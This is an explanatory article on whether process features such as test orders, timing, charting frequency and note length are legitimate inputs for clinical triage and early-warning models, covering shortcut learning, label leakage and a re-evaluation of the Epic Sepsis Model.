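# When test orders, note length and clinician activity are legitimate signals for medical triage

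## What is a process feature, and why might it be a shortcut?

Triage means deciding which patients need attention first. A nurse does it when people arrive at an emergency department, and ward staff keep doing it through a hospital stay, because patients who seemed stable can get worse. To help, hospitals use early warning systems, which are scores that staff or software update during the stay to flag patients likely to deteriorate. Two of the most widely used, the Modified Early Warning Score and the National Early Warning Score, are based on vital signs such as pulse, breathing rate and blood pressure. Newer systems use machine learning models, fitted to the records of past patients, to estimate each new patient's risk.

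Such a model can draw on anything in the record, much of which consists of traces of care, such as which tests a doctor ordered, how long a nurse's notes ran and how often somebody charted a pulse. These traces predict outcomes. In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) found that for 118 of 174 laboratory tests, the timing of the order predicted three-year survival more accurately than the result did. Researchers disagree about how to interpret this. A doctor who orders a test has usually seen the patient, so the order may reflect a judgement that no instrument recorded. But if a model relies on the order, its prediction may only restate the doctor's own suspicion as a number.

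### What the record holds

An electronic health record is the file that hospitals and clinics build up as they care for a patient. *Sepsis in silico* (2025) lists the usual contents as demographic details, codes for diagnoses and procedures, vital signs, laboratory results, imaging, medications and physicians' notes. Staff enter this information for clinical care and, as *Methods for enhancing the reproducibility of biomedical research findings* (2017) notes, for audit, billing and insurance claims. The purpose affects what they enter. Agniel and colleagues point out that the date beside a diabetes code is the day a physician made the diagnosis, which may be long after the disease began. The billing code for the same visit may depend more on reimbursement policy than on the patient's reason for coming.

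The white blood cell count is a common blood test. Bacterial infection can raise the count, and bone marrow failure can lower it. When a patient has the test, the record gains a result, which measures the patient's blood, and an order, which shows that somebody requested the test at a certain date and time. The result depends on the patient's body, while the order depends on a person's decision or sometimes only on a hospital's timetable.

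That last possibility matters because a routine order is barely a decision. *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) contrasts a blood test that a doctor orders by hand in the middle of the night with the same test done as part of a standard process. The doctor at night has examined the patient and is worried about something, whereas the standard test is done without anyone singling the patient out.

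A *process feature* is a model input that records what staff or the institution did, such as an order, a note's length or the timing of an entry. A *patient-state feature* is a model input that measures the patient directly, such as a blood pressure or a test result. By these definitions, a routine order is a process feature because it records the application of a hospital policy, even though it carries almost no information about the individual patient. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues use a slightly different classification, which separates "clinician-initiated" data from the rest and groups routine orders with the measurements.

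A single entry can supply both kinds of input. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* (Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues, 2021) describes CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses), an early warning system that uses the fact that a nurse recorded a heart rate but not the heart rate itself. It has 15 counts of events over the previous 12 hours, including vital-sign checks, comments that nurses attach to a reading, doses of as-needed medicine and scheduled doses that a nurse held back. The developers split each count by whether the event fell at a common or an uncommon time of day, which makes 30 inputs. Another 21 inputs come from the content of nursing notes, such as a mention of chest pain. These are harder to classify because the pain is a fact about the patient, but the nurse chose to write it down.

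A developer also cannot remove process features just by deleting the columns that hold them. A white cell result exists only if somebody ordered the count, so the gaps in a table of results show which tests were not ordered. A model given only results can still learn from which patients are missing one.

### The healthcare process model

Hripcsak and Albers (2012) argued in *Next-generation phenotyping of electronic health records* that the record reflects complex processes besides the patient's physiological state, and that researchers should study the record in its own right. Agniel and colleagues credit them with the *healthcare process model*, in which the record is only an indirect measure of the patient's true state because it is produced by a recording process.

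In rough outline, a patient has a condition, part of which shows. A clinician examines the patient, forms a belief, and acts on it by ordering a test, prescribing, writing a note or leaving the patient to sleep. The record contains these actions and any measurements they produced. A model receives only the record and has to infer the earlier stages from it. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues also explicitly draw a loop in which the clinician's action changes the patient's physiology, which then prompts the next action.

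Health record data also reflect things that have nothing to do with the patient. Agniel and colleagues mention changing standards of care, the time it takes to enter an order on the computer, and whether the laboratory runs a given test at night or on weekends. They also cite research in which financial incentives to screen for depression greatly increased the number of new depression-related diagnoses, which could happen without any change in how many people were depressed.

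How much the care process distorts the data seems to depend on the setting. *Estimating summary statistics for electronic health record laboratory data* (2018) reports that the care process did not appear to have much influence on glucose measurements in intensive care, plausibly because staff there monitor glucose so closely. The paper presents its general claim, that care processes bias laboratory data in measurable ways, as an unproven hypothesis.

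Agniel and colleagues argue that the effects of the recording process contain information that can improve predictive models, so developers should not remove them from the data as noise. Rossetti and colleagues applied this idea by finding patterns in how clinicians use the record system, interpreting them as proxies for the clinicians' decisions and expertise, and feeding them to a model. This approach could also have a practical benefit. Nurses can find it hard to articulate or justify a worry based on subtle signs, according to *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* (2026), particularly when the vital signs have not changed and no prediction model has reached its threshold. A score that detected this worry from the nurse's charting might bring it to a doctor's attention sooner.

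### What designers want and what training rewards

The case against process features begins with how developers build these models. They want a model that finds sick patients, but nobody can write down the full rule for doing that. Instead, they collect past records, label each with the outcome that followed, and adjust the model until its predictions match the outcomes. The model learns to use any input that improves the match. Staff concentrate on the patients they believe are sick, and they are right often enough that a model can score well by finding the patients staff already treat as sick. This is a specification problem, because training rewards something other than what the designers wanted, though the two usually coincide.

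Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues give the example of chest pain. Doctors who suspect a heart attack order troponin, a blood test for damage to the heart muscle. A model may learn that patients with a troponin order are more likely to be having a heart attack, combine this with their age and other illnesses, and predict deaths in hospital very well. The researchers doubt that such a prediction would help anyone make a clinical decision. Their doubt seems reasonable, because the doctor who ordered the test already suspected a heart attack.

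Sometimes the outcome a model predicts, like its inputs, depends on what staff decide to do. In CONCERN, a patient counted as having deteriorated at the first of several events: death in hospital, cardiac arrest, sepsis, an unplanned transfer to intensive care, or a call to the rapid response team. Transfers and calls are staff decisions, so to the extent that the model predicts them, it is using staff behaviour to predict staff decisions.

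*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. In one of its examples, a classifier successfully detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and predicted pneumonia largely from that hospital's pneumonia rate.

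As a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues also trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network easily sorted new pictures with the same layout, but it guessed at random when the researchers moved the shapes, because it had learned their positions. A rule based on shape would also have worked on the original pictures, and so would a count of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The researchers note that no one can tell which of these rules a network is using as long as the test pictures follow the same pattern as the training pictures. Simply collecting more data does not remove the shortcuts.

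Shortcuts have no agreed formal definition. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes this and proposes one that depends on comparing one feature with another. For triage, the most useful definition is based on the designers' purpose: a *shortcut* is a pattern that lets a model score well on the training or test data without doing the task its designers intended.

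This is a little broader than defining a shortcut by its failure elsewhere. Doctors at the next hospital also order troponin for the patients they suspect, so a model that relies on the order may stay accurate when it moves there. It would then pass the test that the pneumonia classifier failed, yet still not find a single patient whom the staff had missed. Whether that counts as failure depends on what the designers wanted, and Geirhos and colleagues grant that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". The model may be doing its job if the aim was to forecast how many patients will die this week, but not if the aim was to warn about patients nobody is worried about.

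### Why accuracy does not settle the matter

Researchers use a few standard measures to report how well these models perform. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who does not, with 0.5 as chance. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who turn out to have the outcome. A hazard ratio is the rate at which an event occurs in one group divided by the rate in another, counting only patients who have not yet had it, so a ratio of 2 means twice the rate. A likelihood ratio is the probability of a finding among patients who have the outcome divided by its probability among patients who do not.

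None of these figures depends on where a prediction came from. Suppose one model ranks the patients on a ward by their physiology and another ranks them by how much attention the nurses are paying them. If the nurses are good, the two rankings will be nearly the same, and so will the two AUROCs. The models will differ on patients who are sick but unnoticed, for whom a triage model would be most useful. A well-run ward has few such patients, and because the AUROC averages over every pairing of a patient who has the outcome with one who does not, a model could miss them all with very little drop in its AUROC.

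Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues supported this worry by training models on demographic details and hospital charges, without vital signs or test results. These models came fairly close to the published accuracy of models that had the full record. They conclude that when a model learns from clinicians' actions and is meant to change what clinicians do, its developers should have to show that it adds something to what the clinician already suspects. A high AUROC cannot show that. The informative cases are those in which the clinician's action suggests a different level of risk from the patient's actual state. In one case they describe, a doctor orders a test because she suspects a condition with a poor prognosis. The result comes back normal and she rules the condition out, but the model may still rate the patient as high risk because the test was ordered.

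### An example with invented figures

In this invented example, 1,000 people arrive at an emergency department with chest pain, and 100 of them are having a heart attack. Clinicians order a troponin test for 90 of those 100 and for 180 of the other 900.

| | Heart attack | No heart attack | Total | Risk of heart attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Troponin ordered | 90 | 180 | 270 | 33% |
| No troponin order | 10 | 720 | 730 | 1.4% |

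The order clearly predicts the heart attack, but whether a triage model should use it depends largely on timing, because a score that sorts people at the door cannot use a decision a doctor makes an hour later. It also depends on who uses the score. The doctor who placed an order already knows what prompted it, but a colleague on the next shift may not, and a hospital that replaces the doctor's examination with the score will lose the orders the score relies on. Orders also keep their predictive meaning only while clinicians order tests as they did when the developers collected the data. Care is also unequal, and if staff are slower to suspect serious illness in some patients, those patients will have fewer orders and shorter notes. A model that treats attention as a sign of sickness will then rank them lower than it should.

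## What do test orders, note length and charting activity reveal about a patient?

Agniel and colleagues compared test results with the timing of test orders for 669,452 patients seen at two large Boston hospitals between July 2005 and July 2006. They excluded people over 89 and those whose age or sex was unknown. They then checked whether the hospitals' records showed each patient alive in July 2009. Apart from HIV tests, they included every laboratory test that had numeric results and that at least 1,000 patients had received in the final year, for a total of 272 tests.

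Their first experiment did not use the test results. For each of 272 tests, a simple statistical model predicted survival from the patient's age, sex, race and whether they had the test. Having the test had a statistically significant association with survival for 233 of the tests. For 211 of these, patients who had the test were more likely to die, and blood gas tests had some of the highest odds. For the other 22, patients who had the test were less likely to die. These included cholesterol and prostate-specific antigen tests, which doctors at the two hospitals typically ordered at routine checkups. The link between a test order and a patient's health therefore depends on why doctors usually order that test.

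The second experiment compared a test's result with its timing. The result included the value and any high or low flag. The timing included the hour, the day of the week and, for patients who had received the same test before, the time since that test. The researchers could model pairs of tests in this way for 210 of the 272 tests. For 36 of those, neither the result nor the timing improved on predictions from age, sex and race. Timing did better than the result for 118 of the remaining 174, as mentioned earlier.

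The gap between tests was most often the best single predictor. It ranked first for 76 of the 210 tests, compared with 56 for the value and 47 for the hour. When the researchers used only one test per patient, which left no gap to measure, the value was the best single predictor about as often as the hour. Much of timing's lead therefore seems to come from how soon somebody repeated the test. The value predicted better than the timing for some tests that matter in emergencies, including lactate and troponin. For 127 of the 210 tests, a model that used both value and timing did better than a model that used either alone.

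### A normal result at four in the morning

The timing of a white blood cell count can matter more than its result. Among patients who had the test, 92.9% survived three years, compared with 95.0% of all patients. They were somewhat older, but their odds of death were still 1.45 times as high after adjustment for age, sex and race. As a doctor would expect, tested patients with a normal count survived more often (94.3%) than those with a low count (86.7%) or a high one (87.9%). But Agniel and colleagues found that patients with normal counts taken at unusual times could fare worse than those with abnormal counts taken at ordinary times.

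| Normal count | Survival | Abnormal count | Survival if low | Survival if high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At 4 am | 85.4% | At 4 pm | 93.0% | 91.4% |
| On a Sunday | 87.8% | On a Wednesday | 87.4% | 88.8% |
| Less than a day after the last count | 78.9% | At least a year after the last count | 97.4% | 95.3% |

The researchers explain the first row by saying that doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night. That is probably part of the explanation, but hospital schedules also affect when blood is drawn. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, a review of daily rhythms in patient records, describes how staff routinely collect blood in the early morning so that the results are ready for the team's round three or four hours later. A count at 4 am may therefore show only that the patient is staying in hospital. Agniel and colleagues found that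 early-morning counts were much more likely to come from inpatients, and that controlling for the clinical setting explained some, but not all, of the association between hour and survival.

The models in this study are also deliberately simple. Each contains one kind of test and no diagnoses or medicines, with the test result entered as only one or two numbers. Doctors use far more information than that to judge a patient. Even where the timing of a test predicted better than its result, it might not predict better than a full set of vital signs and laboratory values. Timing can also reflect the patient's biology as well as their care, because the levels of some substances in the blood vary with the time of day.

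### The first day's bill

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues trained models without vital signs, test results or notes, and these models show how much a model can learn from a day of hospital activity. The data covered 42.9 million hospital stays at 973 hospitals between 2013 and 2018, and consisted largely of itemised charges. The first-day charges for one heart attack patient include an electrocardiogram, two troponin tests, a blood culture, aspirin, heparin and a bed with heart monitoring. The bill lists the troponin tests but not their results.

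The researchers built three models, adding inputs each time. The first used demographic details such as age and type of insurance. The second added what the hospital knew at admission, such as whether the case was an emergency, and the third added every charge from the first calendar day. They compared the third model with a published benchmark that used the full record.

| Outcome | AUROC with first-day charges | AUROC of full-record benchmark |
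|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Long stay (about a week or more) | 0.82 | 0.86 |

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe the gap as modest, which slightly understates it for deaths. With an AUROC of 0.89, the model ranks the survivor as the higher risk in about 11 of every 100 pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, compared with about 5 for the benchmark.

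The comparison is also imperfect in other ways. The benchmark used data from 216,221 patients at two hospitals, and its developers tuned it to each hospital. It had the full first 24 hours of data, whereas the charges model had data only up to midnight, so a patient who arrived at 11:30 pm contributed just half an hour of care. These differences put the charges model at a disadvantage. But the two groups of patients also differed, which could have favoured either model because some groups are easier to rank than others.

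The models without any charges achieved most of the benchmark's performance, so a good part of the 0.89 may come from age, insurance and the circumstances of admission rather than the charges. The closeness of the scores also doesn't show that the benchmark model relied on orders, because two models can reach similar scores from different information.

The study is more useful as a template for a *process-only baseline*, a model trained only on process features and compared with the full model. Developers can build one on their own patients, with the same outcome and prediction time as the full model, which removes the differences that make the published comparison hard to interpret. If the full model scores 0.90 and the baseline 0.89, the vital signs and test results add almost nothing to the ranking that the hospital's activity already provides, and the developers have little basis for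 claiming that their model detects illness independently of staff. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues want models to beat their figures before anyone claims that the models can guide clinicians.

The patient's physiology can still matter when the baseline is high. Staff respond to physiology, so a model based on measurements might do just as well. To find out, a developer also needs to build a model with only patient-state features, then add the process features and see how performance changes.

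In *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, Pike (2026) tested models that predicted death in hospital from the first 48 hours of an intensive care stay. On 21,682 patients, a model that mainly used the latest measurements had an AUROC of 0.849. Adding summaries of how the measurements had changed raised it to 0.870. Once the model had this information, adding the timing and frequency of measurement raised the AUROC only slightly, to 0.876. Timing and frequency might add more on an ordinary ward, where staff measure patients less often and have more discretion about when to do it.

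### Charting and notes

Charting frequency can be informative in much the same way as the gap between blood tests. Agniel and colleagues cite earlier research in which acute care patients whose nurses recorded vital signs more often were more likely to have a cardiac arrest. A worried nurse returns to the bedside sooner. Ward policy sets a minimum number of checks, so the checks beyond that minimum are probably the informative ones. This is a reason for CONCERN, the nursing-documentation system, to count entries at common and uncommon hours separately.

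None of these results is direct evidence about note length. Agniel and colleagues studied laboratory tests, the charges data contained no notes, and none of the CONCERN inputs described earlier measures a note's length. Length may not behave in the same way. An order is a single decision with a recorded time, while a note's length depends on how much the writer had to report, as well as templates, billing requirements and how much text the writer copied from the day before. The sickest patients could even have shorter notes, if staff are too busy at the bedside to write much.

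Note length is also hard to separate from content. A longer note has room for more symptoms, so a model that uses length may be using a rough count of the patient's problems. A developer using note length should check whether it still predicts the outcome among patients whose notes mention the same findings, and should probably count only newly written text. The number of notes needs a similar check, because a patient under three specialist teams will collect more notes than a patient under one, regardless of how sick clinicians think either patient is.

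### Cues that survive when the column goes

Even in a table, missing results show which tests nobody ordered. Many newer models instead take a sequence of events, which ties the order to the result even more closely. *LabTOP* (2025) describes a model that predicts laboratory results and represents each event by its time, type, medical code, value and unit. A creatinine result of 1.2 therefore also records that somebody measured creatinine at a certain time. Deleting only the value leaves evidence of the order, so a developer who wants to remove that evidence has to delete the whole event, including the result.

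The same issue affects foundation models, which developers train on large amounts of general data before adapting them to particular tasks. This training is often self-supervised, meaning that the model learns from unlabelled data by predicting hidden or future parts of it. Some developers want these models to learn from the traces that care leaves in the data. *Missingness-Aware Prior-Data Fitted Network for Irregular Clinical Time-Series* (2026) reports that recent self-supervised methods for health records deliberately use which measurements are present and which are missing. *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026), a review of models that predict how a patient's state will evolve, recommends that the part of the model that summarises the patient should also model the observation process, meaning which measurements are taken and when.

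A developer who does not want a model to use the pattern of testing might try filling in the missing values, so that every patient appears to have had every test. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* filled in missing values for 39 laboratory measurements before training its prediction model. The paper acknowledges that the model still had partial access to the pattern of measurement, and it reports separate analyses of how much that pattern contributed.

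Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues (2026), in *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data*, explain mathematically why this is hard to avoid. Suppose a developer stores each patient's lactate level and writes −1 for patients who never had the test. The lactate column then shows exactly who had a test ordered, because every patient with a value other than −1 did. Filling in more plausible values hides the order only partly, unless the invented values for untested patients have the same distribution as the real values for tested ones. But doctors order lactate for patients they are worried about, so untested patients probably have lower levels on average. To hide the order completely, the developer would have to give them values that are too high.

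Written notes mix these cues with medical content even more tightly. A phrase such as "troponin sent, will repeat in three hours" contains an order, a plan and a suspicion. A language model given the note receives all three, and deleting every such phrase would also remove some of the medical content. The model may not use the cues to estimate risk, since it can ignore part of its input. A developer could test this by keeping the recorded findings fixed and changing only the traces of care, for instance by removing the mention of the order or moving it from 3 am to 3 pm. If the estimated risk changes a lot, the model is relying on those traces.

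### Three reasons an order can predict an outcome

Suppose a doctor orders a lactate test at 2 am, and the patient later dies. The order may have predicted the death because it reflected *recorded severity*. The patient's blood pressure had been falling all evening, the nurse had entered each reading, and almost any doctor would have ordered the test. *Feature importance analysis for patient management decisions* (2026) found that laboratory and medication orders often follow simple patterns, such as recent values or the time since an earlier order. Such an order gives little new information to a model that already has the blood pressure readings.

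The order may instead reflect *private information*, which is whatever a clinician has noticed about a patient that is not in the recorded patient-state features. Perhaps the patient's skin looked grey, or his wife mentioned that he was not making sense. Defenders of process features usually have this kind of information in mind. *Extracting Physician Group Intelligence from Electronic Health Records* notes that a doctor's decision to order a test can draw on past experience and on information that nobody has coded in the record. *Joint Modeling of Longitudinal EHR Data with Shared Random Effects* (2026) uses a related statistical term, "informative observation", for cases in which the decision to measure depends on health-related factors that the recorded variables do not fully capture.

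The order may also reflect *routine or setting*. The test may be standard at 2 am on that unit, and the hospital may send high-risk patients there. Ordering habits also vary between doctors and institutions. *On Missingness Features in Machine Learning Models for Critical Care* lists limited resources, local culture and the physician in charge among the possible influences. In this case the order helps to predict the death even though nobody has noticed anything about the individual patient.

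Most orders probably mix all three sources. For example, a doctor may order a lactate test because the patient's blood pressure is slightly low, the patient looks unwell and the test is easy to get on that unit. This matters for triage because a model gains something different from each source, and an AUROC cannot separate their contributions.

### Does the trace add anything to the measurements?

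A more precise test asks whether process features still predict the outcome when the recorded state of the patient is already known. Let Y be the outcome, P the process features and X the recorded patient state. The condition is

I(Y; P | X) > 0

The expression on the left is the *conditional mutual information*. It measures how much learning P reduces uncertainty about Y, on average, for someone who already knows X. It equals H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, P), where H is the remaining uncertainty, usually measured in bits. It is zero when P adds no information about Y beyond what X provides.

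Suppose 200 patients have identical recorded measurements, and 20 of them die. Doctors ordered a night-time test for 100 of the 200. If 10 patients died in each group, the order would provide no extra information about who dies. If 16 died among those with the order and 4 among those without, it would provide about 0.03 bits per patient. Even this small amount of information corresponds to a fourfold difference in the risk of death, which could not be detected from the measurements.

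Nobody has 200 identical patients, so researchers often fit one model with X and another with X and P, then compare their errors on new patients. They can measure these errors with log loss, which penalises a wrong prediction more heavily the higher the probability the model gave it. For ideal models, the fall in log loss equals the conditional mutual information. In Pike's intensive care data, adding observation patterns to the measurements reduced log loss from 0.284 to 0.279. A model that gave every patient the average risk of death would have a log loss of about 0.400, so the observation patterns removed roughly a twentieth as much uncertainty as the other inputs had. This estimate is rough because real models are not ideal and, as Pike notes, adding a large block of features also changes how a model uses the rest.

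*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test of the same condition that does not require a model of the outcome. It tests whether a human expert's decisions contain information about the outcome that no algorithm could extract from the recorded features. An expert's decision can take the place of P because a decision to admit a patient is also an entry in the record.

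Their test pairs patients whose recorded features are identical, or as close as possible. For each pair, a computer chooses at random, with equal odds, whether to swap the decisions experts made about the two patients. If the decisions depend only on the recorded features plus chance, the swapped decisions should match the outcomes about as well as the real ones. The computer repeats the swapping many times and counts how often the swapped decisions match the outcomes at least as well as the real ones. If that almost never happens, the experts were using something beyond the recorded features.

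Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three hospitals with acute bleeding in the gut. The features were the nine inputs to the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard risk score based on blood pressure, pulse, two blood tests and a few other facts. The decision was whether to admit the patient. The outcome was bad if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and was readmitted within 30 days.

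The doctors were less accurate overall than a simple rule, but they told apart patients with identical features better than chance would explain. They admitted 86% of patients, and their decision matched the outcome 55% of the time. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 was right 60% of the time and caught nearly as many of the bad outcomes (98% against the doctors' 99%). The paired test took 1,000 pairs of patients with identical features and swapped the decisions within each pair. This changed the number of errors in only 44 pairs, because in the rest the two patients had the same decision or the same outcome. In 42 of those 44, the swap added errors, because the doctors had admitted the patient who went on to have a bad outcome and sent home the one who did not. Chance would almost never produce a split that uneven.

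So the doctors knew something that the nine inputs did not contain, even though a simple rule was more accurate overall. This is decent evidence that traces of clinical judgement can carry new information, so a developer cannot dismiss them by showing that an algorithm outperforms the clinicians.

### Why a positive result is not proof of private information

A positive result depends on what the researchers include in X. The Glasgow-Blatchford score does not include whether a patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. A doctor might learn this from the patient or from the record. If it is in the record, the information is not private to the doctor, and a developer could add it to the model. Alur and colleagues report similar results with other sets of features, but those results also depend on the features chosen.

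The form of X also matters. If X contains only the latest blood pressure, frequent charting may predict death because nurses chart more often when the pressure is falling. The readings that show the fall are in the record, but the model never received them. In Pike's data, moving from the latest values to summaries of change improved prediction more than adding the observation patterns afterwards did. A researcher who had tested the patterns against the latest values alone could have credited the patterns with some of the improvement that the summaries provided.

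The setting can produce a positive result even if no clinician notices anything. Suppose two wards have patients with the same recorded measurements. One ward requires nurses to chart every hour, and 15% of its patients die. The other requires charting every four hours, and 5% die. Charting frequency predicts death, so the conditional information is above zero, even though the nurses only followed a schedule. Adding the ward to X would remove the effect in this example. In a real hospital, a researcher could also add the hour and the doctor, but could not list every feature of the setting that might matter.

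The decision may also affect the outcome, which Alur and colleagues name as an important limitation of their method. In their study, only an admitted patient could have an urgent procedure in hospital, and only a discharged patient could count as readmitted. They argue that the problem is smaller than it looks, because a gastrointestinal specialist usually decides on the procedure, not the emergency doctor who admitted the patient. An ordinary test order could affect the outcome in either direction, since the result may lead to a treatment that saves the patient.

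To separate what the lactate level reveals about the outcome from what the test order reveals, a researcher would need the lactate levels of patients who were never tested. Shahin and colleagues prove that a researcher cannot separate the two from a single dataset when ordering can depend on the level itself. Suppose 10 of 100 untested patients die. If those 10 had high lactate and the other 90 did not, the level would have been very informative. If both groups had the same distribution of lactate levels, the level would not have helped a doctor predict who would die. The hospital's records would be identical in either case. In a small numerical example from the paper, two such possibilities match on everything observed, but the level and the order together carry 0.247 bits of information about the outcome in one and 0.556 bits in the other.

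Different data would help, but more records of the same kind would not. For a month, a hospital could measure lactate in every patient who arrived and have doctors note whether they would have ordered the test. Researchers could then compare patients with the same lactate level. If the doctors' choices still predicted who died, lactate could not explain the difference in deaths. Before attributing that difference to something the doctors had seen, researchers would also need to compare patients in the same unit, during the same hours and with the same other measurements.

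## Does the feature exist before the decision it is meant to inform?

A lactate order at 2 am may reflect something that only the doctor noticed, but it comes too late for a score calculated at midnight. Timing needs an explicit rule because developers train models on the records of finished hospital stays, which contain both the midnight readings and the 2 am order, so a model can use both to calculate the midnight score.

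### A rule about time

Data scientists call this mistake leakage. Kaufman, Rosset and Perlich, in *Leakage in Data Mining*, describe it as introducing information about the target that "should not be legitimately available to mine from". They consider a feature legitimate only if the model's user can observe it when making the prediction. The later journal version, *Leakage in data mining* (2012), bases the definition on an explicit statement of the modelling goal. A troponin order placed too late to help triage patients on arrival can therefore still be legitimate for a model that runs at midnight to forecast deaths.

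*When Can We Trust Early Warnings?* (2026) is about predicting students' results from their activity on a course website, but it states the rule in a form that also works for hospitals. Let Rᵢ be all the records about patient i, and let τ(r) be the time stamp on record r. The records available at prediction time t are

Rᵢ(≤t) = { r in Rᵢ : τ(r) ≤ t }

and the model's inputs must depend on nothing else:

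xᵢ(t) = φ( Rᵢ(≤t) )

Here φ is a fixed recipe for turning records into inputs, such as "take the latest pulse and count the blood tests".

The paper adds that developers must discard the later records before any other processing. Suppose a developer counts the blood cultures in each stay, attaches the count to the patient's admission record, and only then deletes everything dated after the first day. The count, which includes cultures from day six, remains because the admission record has an early date.

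Developers must also choose which time stamp in the hospital record to use. A blood test has separate times for the order, the blood draw and the result, and a nurse may take a pulse at 2 pm but enter it at 4 pm. The relevant time is when the entry became visible to the software. A developer who uses the time of measurement will train and test the model on a pulse reading that it would not have had for another two hours in real use.

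Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected reports of leakage from 17 research fields, affecting 294 papers, and sorted the errors into eight types. One type is the use of illegitimate features, as in a study that included the use of blood pressure drugs as an input for predicting high blood pressure. They argue that the model would not have this information about a new patient, and that if the patient is already known to take the drugs, the prediction is trivial. They do not divide this type further, because judging a feature takes knowledge of the field and the problem. Instead, they ask researchers to say which features suit the task and why.

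They also object to trivial predictions, even when the feature is available in time. A patient's drug list may well be visible when the model runs, but if it includes treatment for the condition being predicted, the prediction is worthless because somebody has already made the diagnosis.

### Available, but too late

The same thing can happen within a single evening on a ward. Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and early treatment improves survival. In an invented example, a patient's temperature starts to rise at 6 pm. At 8 pm a doctor suspects sepsis and orders blood cultures and antibiotics. At 9 pm the test results meet the formal criteria for sepsis.

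A model that updates every 20 minutes picks up the antibiotic order at 8:20 and gives the patient a high score. A standard evaluation would count this as a success, because the model used only records that existed at 8:20 and predicted sepsis 40 minutes before the official onset. But the score rose because of the doctor's own order, so it gives her no new reason to act.

This is *label leakage*, in which inputs reveal the outcome because they come from someone already recognising or treating it. The usual safeguard is the "no time machine" rule, which bars information from the future. *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care* (2024) argues that the rule is not enough, and that developers should also consider the cadence, perspective and applicability of a model's predictions. Cadence matters a good deal in the example above. A model that runs once,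 at admission, usually predicts before the doctor has formed a suspicion, but one that runs every 20 minutes predicts both before and after that point, and a single accuracy figure mixes the two kinds of prediction together.

To give an early warning, a model must use inputs that exist before the prediction, and it must make the prediction before the clinician acts.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Researchers have examined this problem most closely in the Epic Sepsis Model, which runs inside Epic Systems' electronic health record software. That software covers 54% of patients in the United States, according to a statement by Epic's chief executive cited in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*. The model is a logistic regression, a fairly simple statistical model that adds up weighted inputs, and Epic developed it on pooled data from three health care organisations.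 It gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes, and its inputs include antibiotics.

In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at Michigan tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations (HealthDay, *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question*, 2021). They found an AUROC of 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 on Epic's own fact sheet (Becker's Hospital Review, *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*). The disagreement was partly about when sepsis begins. One of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes alone (Michigan Medicine, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). A billing code generally describes a whole stay and does not give an hour of onset, so an evaluation based on such codes cannot easily exclude scores that came after the patient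 was already septic.

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined how the model performed before clinicians acted. They used its scores from 77,582 adult hospitalisations at Michigan between October 2018 and December 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. They excluded patients who arrived with sepsis, and those who met the sepsis criteria or received treatment before anyone had taken their vital signs.

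They treated orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures and lactate tests as signs that a clinician had started to respond to possible sepsis. At least one of these orders came before the patient met the sepsis criteria in 84.8% of the sepsis cases. The median antibiotic order came 55 minutes before the criteria were met, compared with 46 minutes for blood cultures and 43 minutes for lactate tests.

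For each hospitalisation, the researchers chose a cutoff time and discarded every later score. They used the highest remaining score as the model's prediction for that stay, because a hospital that sets an alert threshold will get an alert if any score crosses it. They calculated the AUROC from these highest scores, then repeated the calculation with an earlier cutoff time.

Suppose a model gives a patient scores of 2, 4, 13, 20 and 45. A clinician orders an antibiotic after the 4, and the patient meets the sepsis criteria after the 20. The highest score is 4 before the order, 20 before the criteria are met and 45 over the whole stay. Michigan's alert threshold was 6, so an evaluation would count this patient as detected if it used scores up to discharge or until the criteria were met, but as missed if it used only scores from before the order.

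| Window closes at | AUROC | Positive predictive value | Share of sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Sepsis criteria met | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| First treatment-related order, or the criteria if earlier | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

In the earliest window, 5% of flagged patients developed sepsis. Since 4.9% of all patients did, a hospital would have done about as well by flagging patients at random.

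The researchers also ended the evaluation window at each kind of order separately. The AUROC was 0.61 before orders for fluids but only 0.53 before orders for blood cultures, which doctors may request when they strongly suspect sepsis. It was 0.55 before the first treatment (antibiotics or fluids) and 0.49 before the first diagnostic test (lactate or cultures). Kamran and colleagues take this as a sign that the model gained accuracy from clinicians' decisions to test. They acknowledge that the diagnostic orders tended to come earlier, which makes prediction harder for any model.

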